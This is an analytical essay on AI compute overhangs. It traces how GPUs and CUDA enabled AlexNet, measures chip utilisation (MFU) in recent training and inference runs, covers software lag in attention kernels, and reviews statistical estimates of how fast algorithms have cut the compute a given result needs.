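A graphics chip draws a picture by doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training a neural network involves similarly repetitive arithmetic, but for years programmers had no convenient way to run it on these chips. Until 2007 they had to rewrite a calculation as a series of drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). A few people did so anyway. The Chip Letter's *Happy 18th Birthday CUDA* mentions a 2006 image-recognition network that ran four times as fast on a graphics chip as on an ordinary processor.

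CUDA, from the chipmaker Nvidia, made this much easier. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026), it let developers program graphics chips directly in C. BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform* dates the design's unveiling to 2006 and the software's release to 2007. Gamers were already paying for the hardware, so a researcher could try it for a few hundred dollars. The most important difference from the Connection Machine is that Nvidia had another market and could afford to wait for scientific software, while Thinking Machines depended on subsidies.

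Useful results in AI took another two years. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained neural networks on an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a two-core processor running a highly tuned mathematical library, with the largest gains on the largest networks. It cut the training time for a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. By comparison, other researchers' recent networks of the same type had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

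Raina and colleagues had to reorganise the training program to get this speed. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card took 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time was for moving data in and out, so they kept the whole network in the card's own memory. They also couldn't give each core different training examples, because each update to the network depended on the one before, so they divided the arithmetic within each update instead.

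In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to see what a very old method could do with more computing. They trained plain neural networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from a standard test. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier methods, which were more complicated, had misread 39 and 40.

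The result shows that the more elaborate methods were largely unnecessary once researchers had enough computing power, though four more digits correctly classified is too small a lead to show that the old method was better. The graphics card ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months for the same run. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their data was hardly new either, since they made extra training images by distorting the standard ones, as others had done in 2003.

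### What the chips, the data and the algorithms contributed to AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the next best entry's was 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that one network had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, and a single network had an error rate of about 18%.

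The chips mattered partly because they let researchers make many attempts. Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes how Krizhevsky adapted CUDA code he had written for a smaller set of images, then spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. At five and a half days per run, a year allows about 66 runs. If an ordinary processor was 40 times slower, as in Cireşan's experiment, each run would have taken about seven months.

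A richer team could have managed without graphics chips. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, trained at Google the same year on 16,000 ordinary processor cores for three days. Graphics chips made experiments of this size cheap enough for a graduate student.

The data was just as necessary. Earlier sets of labelled images typically had tens of thousands of pictures, while the contest supplied 1.2 million. Even that was too few for a network with 60 million parameters, which tended to memorise its training images instead of learning to recognise new ones. The team countered this by training on cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. Otherwise, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and which Karpathy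 later added to the 1989 network.

Most of the algorithms were old. Researchers had been training image networks by backpropagation since the 1980s. The most valuable recent addition was a simpler function for computing each artificial neuron's output. In a test, a smaller network using this function needed only a sixth as many training steps to reach a given accuracy. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold saving equals nearly four years of hardware progress. Refinements to how the network scaled and summarised its signals reduced the contest error by a further 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively.

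We can't divide the 11-point lead neatly among chips, data and algorithms, because each was of little use without the others. More images would not have helped a network too small to learn from them, and a larger network would have memorised a small set of images. But the dates help show which was missing. CUDA had existed since 2007, the contest began in 2010, and Nvidia released the GTX 580 that November. So the software lag, counted from when everything else was available, was about two years, and Krizhevsky spent one of them tuning the network. Counting from CUDA's release gives five years, but for much of that time the data was missing.

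### An idea waiting for hardware

For neural network researchers, AlexNet ended a much longer wait for hardware to catch up with software. In a foreword to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues say many researchers in the 1980s wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from scratch. The networks had needed far more labelled data and computation.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the computers and programming tools of its day, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks lost for decades because they depend on matrix multiplication, which ordinary processors do slowly. Methods based on logical rules suited the existing machines and programming languages much better. Then the games industry happened to pay for chips that suited neural networks.

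The Connection Machine was the wrong kind of hardware to count as an overhang, but it is easy to mistake for one because Hillis built it for AI and it ended up without the AI software it was meant for. The figures in the Computer History Museum's *CM-1* imply that the whole machine had about 32 megabytes of memory, while AlexNet's parameters alone take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Even with the 2012 program, no one could have trained anything like the original AlexNet on the CM-1.

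Anyone estimating today's overhang faces the same difficulty. Researchers now mostly develop ideas that run well on graphics chips, so the next important algorithm probably will too, but a radically different one might not. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips. If a new method had the same problem, counting AI chips would greatly overstate the usable hardware.

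### From surplus to shortage

After 2012, developers rapidly increased the compute they used for training. AlexNet's two GTX 580s could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in five and a half days of training. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula in the first section, that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 200,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 4.6-fold growth a year for eight years. GPT-3's chips, Nvidia V100s, had about 80 times the peak speed of a GTX 580, so the remaining factor of about 2,600 came from using more chips for longer, which means that most of the growth was in spending.

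In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), the researcher Andy Jones argued that spending on AI could still rise a great deal. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute, while the largest technology companies together spent around $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Jones thought GPT-3 had shown them that scaling up worked, and that it could trigger projects 100 times as large within months. On this view, the companies had been able to build much more powerful systems for some time but had not known it was worth trying.

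Jones was roughly right about the size of the increase but wrong about its speed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, and outsiders estimate that its training used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Companies had the money in 2020, but they still had to buy chips, build data centres and learn how to run much larger training jobs.

By then the AI boom was drawing on a much larger stock of hardware. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman writes that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for games. Manufacturers could switch production to AI chips, so the factories were a redirectable stock and AI developers didn't need the chips already sold to gamers. Newman also counts the world's digital text and the office work already done on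 computers as part of the overhang.

Newman writes that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but also, in the same essay, that it doubles every seven months, which gives only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. A 1,000-fold increase would need a doubling time of just over five months. The lower figure implies 3.3-fold growth a year and the higher one 4.9-fold. Under either figure, growth was very steep and spread over more than four years.

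The surplus then became a shortage as demand for AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, outgrew the supply of chips. Newman reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip about four years old, had been falling but then began to soar. Albergotti (April 2026) wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power, and that OpenAI had shut down its video service Sora to free some up.

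Newman adds in Second Thoughts that by May, AI providers (especially Anthropic) were starting to tighten usage limits or charge by use instead of a flat rate. Companies wouldn't normally ration a product that customers want to pay for if they could easily get more chips.

Other industries also have much less chip production left to redirect to AI. Newman cites a forecast that in 2027 AI will use 69% of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If so, redirecting all the rest would increase AI's supply by at most 45%. Further growth would have to come mainly from new factories or from using each chip better.

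A shortage doesn't rule out a compute overhang, because busy chips may be running inefficient algorithms. After years of rapid building, a better program would have far more chips to run on than it would have had in 2022. As the end of Sora shows, an AI company can also quickly move chips to an AI system it values more.

### How long the lags lasted and how fast they ended

The table compares these two episodes with the arrival of multicore chips in desktop computers.

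| Hardware | Available | Early success | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massively parallel computers | 1985 | 1987, Sandia's three programs | By about 1997, mostly with standard chips |
| Multicore desktop chips | 2005 | 2006, the statistics program Stata | Not yet in 2010 |
| Graphics chips with CUDA | 2007 | 2009–2010, networks trained tens of times faster | After AlexNet in 2012 |

Dating wide use is partly a matter of judgement, but the pattern is fairly clear. Experts with suitable problems succeeded within one to three years. Everyone else took at least five years, because they had to convert their programs, wait for data or find the money. An AI overhang might close faster, since the few companies that run most of the largest AI systems employ the experts and can install a new program across all their chips.

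The end of a software lag can look sudden by one measure and gradual by another. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, then to 15% in 2012. At the earlier pace, the 2012 drop would have taken more than four years. But AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, and nobody put a large stock of idle machines to work that year. Total computing for AI rose steeply over the following decade because investors paid for larger systems after each success. The shift to massively parallel machines was even more gradual because scientists converted their programs one at a time.

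Neither case shows what the overhang argument predicts, which is that a great many AI systems will start running almost as soon as the software exists. The two cases come closer to showing that a new method can abruptly overtake its rivals in one field, on hardware that anyone could have bought two years before.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember graphics chips as an example of software lagging behind hardware only because the software eventually arrived. Suppose engineers build ten unusual machines, and good software arrives for three of them, after two, five and ten years, but never for the other seven. A historian who looks only at the three successes will find an average lag of under six years and may conclude that new hardware eventually gets the software it needs. The record also leaves out hardware that programmers could use immediately, because there was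 no delay to describe. To correct for both omissions, a researcher would have to list every new kind of processor launched in a given period, before knowing which ones succeeded, and follow them all.

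## Observation: how much of the AI hardware in use does useful work

In 2026 AI companies were rationing chips, yet the largest training runs with published figures used less than half of their chips' arithmetic capacity. This unused capacity is the easiest part of a compute overhang to measure, because developers know how many operations a model needs and how many their chips can perform.

### Measuring useful work

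The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP the model needs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip)

Training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, plus some for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. MFU leaves out operations that a program repeats to save memory, so giving the chips unnecessary work doesn't raise it. A chip's own activity gauge is less informative. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), the gauge can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data still registers as busy.

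*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether filtering training data makes models safer, reports a training run that took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip averaged 558 trillion FLOP a second. Nvidia gives a peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so the MFU was 558 ÷ 989, or 56%. Chips can't reach the advertised peak in practice. *Deep Ignorance* cites about 795 trillion as the most an H100 can achieve when multiplying matrices, and the run reached 70% of that.

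Google introduced MFU in 2022 with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Its researchers estimated that GPT-3 had reached about 21% two years earlier, while PaLM reached 46%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure for PaLM. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Some newer runs are back at GPT-3's level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the company Reflection's first open-weight model, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the same average for another language model. Small projects can reach a much higher MFU, as *Neurograf v1* (2026) shows for a family of Romanian models.

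| Model | Year | Chips | MFU in main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | about 21% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| Deep Ignorance | 2025 | 128 Nvidia H100 | 56% |
| Neurograf, mid-sized models | 2026 | 4 Nvidia H100 | 48–52% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 | 21% |

Beam's low MFU is partly a result of its more efficient algorithm. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. This lowers MFU because the chips spend more time passing tokens to each other and each sub-network receives a smaller batch. But a model that used all 501 billion parameters for every token would need 21 times as many operations. Choosing that model for a higher MFU would be a mistake, because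 even at PaLM's 46% it would take almost ten times as long to train on the same text and chips (though it would probably also be a better model).

### Where the rest goes

Over the 21.9 days of Beam's main training run, its 6,144 chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. Training a model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so 13% of the capacity went into useful work.

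Most of the loss occurred while the program was running normally, because the chips had to wait for data from memory or from each other. Reflection found that one minor operation, which rescales numbers between layers, took up so many of a chip's processing units that communication with other chips couldn't start. Using a different version of the operation cut the time per training step by 10%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can also make it two to three times slower, because the network becomes congested.

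Failures also reduced the useful work done in Beam's training run, which had to recover 103 times, or about once every five hours. It typically took ten minutes to resume and another 34 to get back to 90% of full speed. These restarts reduced the average MFU from 21% to 18%. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that the final model kept. For the last fifth of the steps, Reflection introduced fixes that included better hardware checks and a different schedule for saving progress. The share of time spent on kept steps rose from 73% before the fixes to 92% after them, so the same chips made about 26% more progress per day. Meta had already reported more than 90% for Llama 3 in 2024, so Reflection was partly catching up with known practice.

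Small batches and small models also leave chips idle. In the Neurograf project, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, had a much lower MFU than the mid-sized ones because the fixed overhead of starting each operation dominated. Long texts lower MFU as well. EngGPT2's fell from 21% to 14% and then 8% in later stages of training, and Beam's fell to 7.7% when it trained on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. But Reflection's figure overstates the waste because it leaves out the operations for attention, which are only about 2% of the total in Beam's main training run but grow quickly as texts get longer.

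### Why writing text uses so little arithmetic

A trained model answers a request in two phases. It first processes all the tokens in the request together, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time. In this second phase, as the roofline model predicts, the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, because each parameter they fetch is used for only one token.

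SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips, gives figures for the language model GLM-5 in its *InferenceX Articles*. With four-bit parameters, the model must read about 21 gigabytes from memory per token. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, so memory alone limits a single user to about 3,050 tokens a second. Even at that speed, the model would use about 1.4% of the server's peak 16-bit arithmetic.

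Batching many users' requests together uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity, as large batches do in training, but each user waits longer for each token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per chip from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A company that sells fast responses therefore deliberately leaves some arithmetic capacity idle. Batching also can't remove all the memory traffic, because each user's conversation has its own stored data, which the chip must reread for every token.

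Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking takes extra operations but hardly any extra memory traffic, and with the right acceptance rule the quality of the text doesn't change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this made Beam 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast at generating text. When Reflection had the small model propose blocks of 16 tokens instead of 8, the large model rejected most of the later tokens, and the system was slower in 11 of 12 tests.

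### Each new chip needs new code

Attention code provides one of the best public records of software lag in AI. A kernel is a small program that runs one step of a model's work on the chip. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, calculates attention in small blocks so that it uses main memory less often, as the tuned matrix multiplication program did. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts its speed at two to three times that of standard code, with exactly the same mathematical result. FlashAttention's developers have since rewritten it for each generation of Nvidia chips.

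| Version | Chip, with year of release | Best share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 (2020) | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 (2020) | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 (2022) | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 (2022) | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 (2024) | 71% |

Each time, the best code reached about 70–75% of the chip's peak speed two to three years after release, and then the next chip reopened the gap between actual and peak speed. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of peak on the A100 but only 35% on the H100. FlashAttention-3 did not run on the B200 because, according to PyTorch, Nvidia had replaced the matrix multiplication instructions.

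Old code also does poorly on new chips because chipmakers don't speed up every part equally. Attention, for example, alternates between multiplying matrices and calculating exponentials, and a chip can do both at once. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), the H100 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications in one standard block of work and 1,024 for the exponentials. The newer B200 multiplies at twice the rate but calculates exponentials no faster, so it needs 1,024 cycles for each. The H100 could therefore finish the exponentials before the multiplications, but on the B200 any imperfect overlap leaves the multiplication circuits idle. Zadouri and colleagues dealt with this partly by calculating some of the exponentials on circuits meant for ordinary arithmetic.

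The table makes the gap look larger than it was for many users, because Nvidia has its own attention library. FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as the version of that library that Zadouri and colleagues tested. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) presents a later kernel that reaches 1,787 trillion FLOP a second on the B200, or 79% of peak, for attention in which every token can attend to every other. For the kind that language models use to write, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones, the new kernel was only 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 over the attention computation in a full training step.

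### Faster software on unchanged chips

Benchmarks of whole systems show how much a chip's software improves after people start using the chip. In MLPerf, companies submit their best results on standard tasks. Nvidia compared results that it and its partners got about six months apart on the same system, the GB300 NVL72.

| Model and test | Tokens per second per chip, autumn 2025 | April 2026 | Speedup |
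|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with time limits on responses | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without time limits | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with time limits | 170 | 259 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without time limits | 224 | 271 | 1.2 |

Nvidia credits the DeepSeek gains to faster kernels and a more even division of work between chips. The gains were largest for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that had only just joined the benchmark, and smallest for the older and simpler Llama. The largest gain therefore partly reflects how unfinished the first entry was. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that by September Nvidia had achieved further software gains of up to 1.6 times. The 2.8-fold and 1.6-fold gains may come from different tests, so they can't be multiplied to get a total. The Decoder also warns against comparing Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain,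 which came from software, with the 3.1-fold gain AMD announced in the same round, which came from a new chip.

Companies choose what to submit to MLPerf, so independent tests are also useful. SemiAnalysis continually reruns its InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX) because software updates can arrive days apart. Using results up to February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that output per B200 chip had doubled at some response speeds in about four months. Output from Nvidia's older H200 hadn't improved over the same period in one standard setup, because the chip was already running close to its theoretical limit. This is good evidence that the gap closes for a mature chip running a familiar model.

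But a new program can reopen the gap even on a familiar chip. When Red Hat tuned a speech recognition model for MLPerf, changing the batch size raised output by 40%, removing pauses between the main processor and the AI chip added another 13%, and launching kernels in groups added 6%. If these gains multiply, they raise output to about 1.7 times its original level.

### AMD's missing software

Patel and colleagues also tested AMD's MI355X, which by its specifications is about as fast as Nvidia's B200. Its actual performance depended on which techniques the software combined. Large AI companies combine three: separate chips for reading requests and writing answers, sub-networks spread over many chips, and four-bit numbers. AMD's code for each often worked well alone. The MI355X was competitive with the B200 when using eight-bit numbers and separate chips for reading and writing, but it fell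 far behind when the testers combined all three techniques. At high response speeds, spreading the work over several machines was even slower than using one, although calculations from the hardware's specifications predicted a large gain.

This is a clear case of software lag, since the chip had the capacity but lacked code that other companies had already written for other hardware. The lag was also shrinking fast. AMD nearly doubled the chip's output on one version of DeepSeek-R1 in less than two months. HardverFokusz.hu reports that by September 2026, AMD's platform was beating Nvidia's GB200 on an older Llama model, and a cluster of 512 MI355X chips had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's largest entry had only 288 chips, so the DeepSeek result doesn't show that AMD's individual chips were faster.

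### Chips that wait for work

MFU covers only chips that are assigned to a job. Others are idle until they are assigned one, or are held in reserve. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for Beam and kept the other eight ready to replace any that failed, running less important work on them in the meantime.

The best-known public record from a shared training cluster covers almost 100,000 jobs at Microsoft in 2017. The chips assigned to those jobs averaged about 52% GPU utilization, a measure that gives higher figures than MFU. Most of the jobs were small experiments, so the figure is a poor guide to a modern cluster that spends months training one model.

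Services that offer many models must also keep chips ready for models that hardly anyone uses. In Alibaba's model marketplace, 17.7% of the chips served only 1.35% of the requests. Aegaeon, a system that Alibaba and Peking University described in 2025, lets several models share a chip by switching between them from one token to the next. In a trial lasting more than three months, it cut the number of chips needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%. This reduction applies only to unpopular models, so the overhang across the whole marketplace is smaller. If Alibaba achieved the same reduction on the whole 17.7%, it would free about 15% of the marketplace's chips.

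Google had less slack to recover. AlphaEvolve (2025), a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick the best, found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, mainly from machines that had run out of one resource, such as memory, but still had others free. This is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but it is a tiny overhang.

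### AI systems that write kernels

AlphaEvolve also improved the code that trains Google's Gemini models. It made one important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of a kernel's running time, so by Amdahl's law this kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Separately, AlphaEvolve sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. To double the speed of a whole training run, an AI system would have to improve most of the run's kernels and the communication between chips.

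Researchers are now attempting something closer to that. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes using AI to develop whole training frameworks for Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's H100. *CAKE* (2026) pairs AI agents with a compiler to improve kernels. If such methods work well, they could help most with chips like AMD's and Huawei's, which fewer programmers write software for. One company's AI agents could rewrite in weeks software that took Nvidia's engineers years to build.

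SemiAnalysis was more cautious in an August 2026 article about TileRT, a system that merges the thousands of kernels a model normally runs into one that runs continuously. TileRT generated up to 494 tokens a second for a single user on eight B200 chips, 3.6 times the best conventional result with the same eight-bit numbers. But it supports only a few models, can serve only one user at a time and needs substantial new engineering for each model design. SemiAnalysis found that AI coding agents speed up tuning within known templates, but that inventing new transformations still takes human experts. This may change soon, given how fast AI programming is improving.

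TileRT also suggests that software can be slow to catch up with hardware. Nvidia had been shipping the B200 for well over a year when an outside team found a more than threefold gain for single users. Most companies had been tuning for total output, which was more profitable, so software lagged behind the hardware for longer in serving single users.

### Smaller numbers, higher peaks

Developers can also speed up a chip by storing numbers in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the memory traffic and, on chips with suitable circuits, roughly doubles the peak arithmetic speed. With the speed for each user held constant, Beam's output on eight chips was 1.5 times as high with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and at least 2.4 times as high with four-bit numbers.

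Gains from lower-precision number formats should be counted separately, because they raise the peak itself. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which trains with four-bit numbers, divides its throughput by the 16-bit peak and notes that the result measures effective speed, not how busy the four-bit circuits are. Suppose a chip's four-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak. A developer who switches from a 16-bit run at 40% of the 16-bit peak to a four-bit run at 80% of that same peak has doubled the training speed. But the chip is now working at 20% of its four-bit peak, so the unused throughput has grown.

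Much of that new peak may be hard to use. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), the newer B300 had 1.5 times the four-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200. But on one long text, the paper's attention kernel ran slightly slower on the B300, at 2,945 trillion FLOP a second against 2,998 trillion, because other parts of the chip had become the bottleneck. Developers also can't keep halving the number of bits, since going from 16 to four takes two halvings and only two more would reach a single bit.

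### How large the gap is and how fast it closes

At the same precision, a run that uses 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast, or twice as fast if the practical limit is 80% of peak, as on the H100. Beam's 13% over the whole run leaves room in principle for a speedup of almost eight times, but a mixture-of-experts model will probably never come close. When a model generates text, peak arithmetic is a misleading ceiling, because memory would limit the program long before it used all the idle circuits.

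For a given chip and program, the lag is fairly short. The best attention code took two to three years to approach its limit, and gains on the inference benchmarks were 1.2 to 2.8 times within six months. Chipmakers also seem to be preparing software earlier. Nvidia (2026) reported in November that its new Vera Rubin system was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip as a well-tuned GB300 system in its first MLPerf training tests. Newer software had already improved some of those results by the time Nvidia published them.

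For whole training runs, the gap between peak and used throughput has not closed. Beam's 21% utilization in 2026 equals the estimate for GPT-3 in 2020, even though programmers had six more years to learn. In that time they moved to new chips, larger clusters, sparser models and longer texts, and each change widened the gap again. Unused throughput therefore looks more like a permanent result of rapid change than a reserve that grows every year.

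Using all of the idle capacity at once would have a modest effect. If every AI company somehow raised its MFU from 40% to 100% overnight, that would be like having 2.5 times as many chips. The industry's computing capacity already grows by that factor about every nine months, based on Steve Newman's figure of a seven-month doubling time.

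## Statistical estimates: how fast the compute needed for a given result has fallen

Perfect use of every chip would give AI developers only a few times more useful arithmetic, while better algorithms could give them far more. To gauge how much, researchers compare existing models and estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Their estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of 60, and much of the spread comes from what each study counts and assumes.

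### Fitting a curve to past models

Suppose one developer reaches a certain pretraining loss in 2020 with 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and another reaches the same loss in 2022 with 10^22. The compute needed has fallen eightfold in two years, or about 2.8 times a year. Two models hardly ever match so exactly, so researchers fit a curve to many models at once. A simple version is:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ (*C* × *g*^*t*)^*k*

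Here *C* is the training compute and *t* is the number of years since a starting date. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. *A* and *k* describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. *g* is the yearly algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. If *g* is 3, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP two years after the starting date does as well as one trained at the start with 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A computer searches for the values of *E*, *A*, *k* and *g* that best fit the recorded losses.

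*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a more detailed curve, with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training text. It used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, one from Wikipedia and the other mostly from newspaper articles. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Growth in training compute over the same period contributed even more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

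The 90% interval for the halving time is very wide, from about two months to 22 months, which corresponds to the compute needed falling by a factor of 64 a year at the fast end and 1.5 at the slow end. The fast end can't be right for the whole period. Halving every two months for eleven years would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 7 × 10^19. Training AlexNet took at most 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in 2012, so at that rate training a network like it would have taken less than one operation by 2023.

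The compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 93,000 over 11 years, at the central estimate. This is far more than could be gained by putting idle arithmetic circuits to use.

### Higher estimates from recent models

Loss on old newspaper articles is a poor guide to how well a model writes programs or solves mathematics problems. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure this more directly, but each one becomes useless once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by giving every model a capability *c* and every benchmark a difficulty *d*:

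expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

The number *s* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula works much like the Elo system in chess, with benchmarks as the opponents. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Using this single scale of capability, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

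Some of the difference between threefold and sixfold may come from what each study measures. Benchmark scores also rise with better post-training, which pretraining loss does not reflect. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted to favour whatever succeeded.

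Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published the same month, gave a still higher estimate. For each level of capability, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60 times.

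Critics objected that a few inefficient models inflate these rates, especially Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capabilities. For example, the first model to reach some capability level might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the best methods available could have reached it with 10^25. If an efficient developer reaches the same level a year later with 5 × 10^24, the measured gain is tenfold, although the best methods have improved only twofold.

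Scher's title partly addresses this by using the word "catch-up". A follower can match that first model with a tenth of its compute, whatever the reason, so the tenfold figure helps predict how soon other groups can copy a leading system. But estimating a compute overhang requires knowing what new software would add to the best software already in use, and the twofold figure is the right one for that.

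### How assumptions change the answer

Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more training compute, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. If training compute grows exactly fourfold a year and the removable part of the loss, everything above *E*, falls by 13% a year, all three rows below fit those trends equally well.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth from compute and algorithms together | Fall in removable loss from ten times the compute alone |
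|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 14% |
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 11% |
| 16-fold | 64-fold | 7% |

The less a researcher thinks extra compute helps, the more progress they attribute to algorithms. To choose between the rows, researchers need small and large models made by the same methods in the same year, but the leading developers rarely publish enough detail about their models.

Outsiders often have to guess the compute as well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. If a study puts a recent model's training compute at 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the true figure is 5 × 10^25, it will understate the efficiency gain since earlier models by a factor of four.

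Another problem is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their efficiency gains grow with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

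Davidson describes how a company would probably calculate its own yearly gain from better methods. Say it trained its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. The company could instead run the 2026 methods with only the 2025 budget of 10^25. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. The first figure is higher because the larger budget made the new methods look better.

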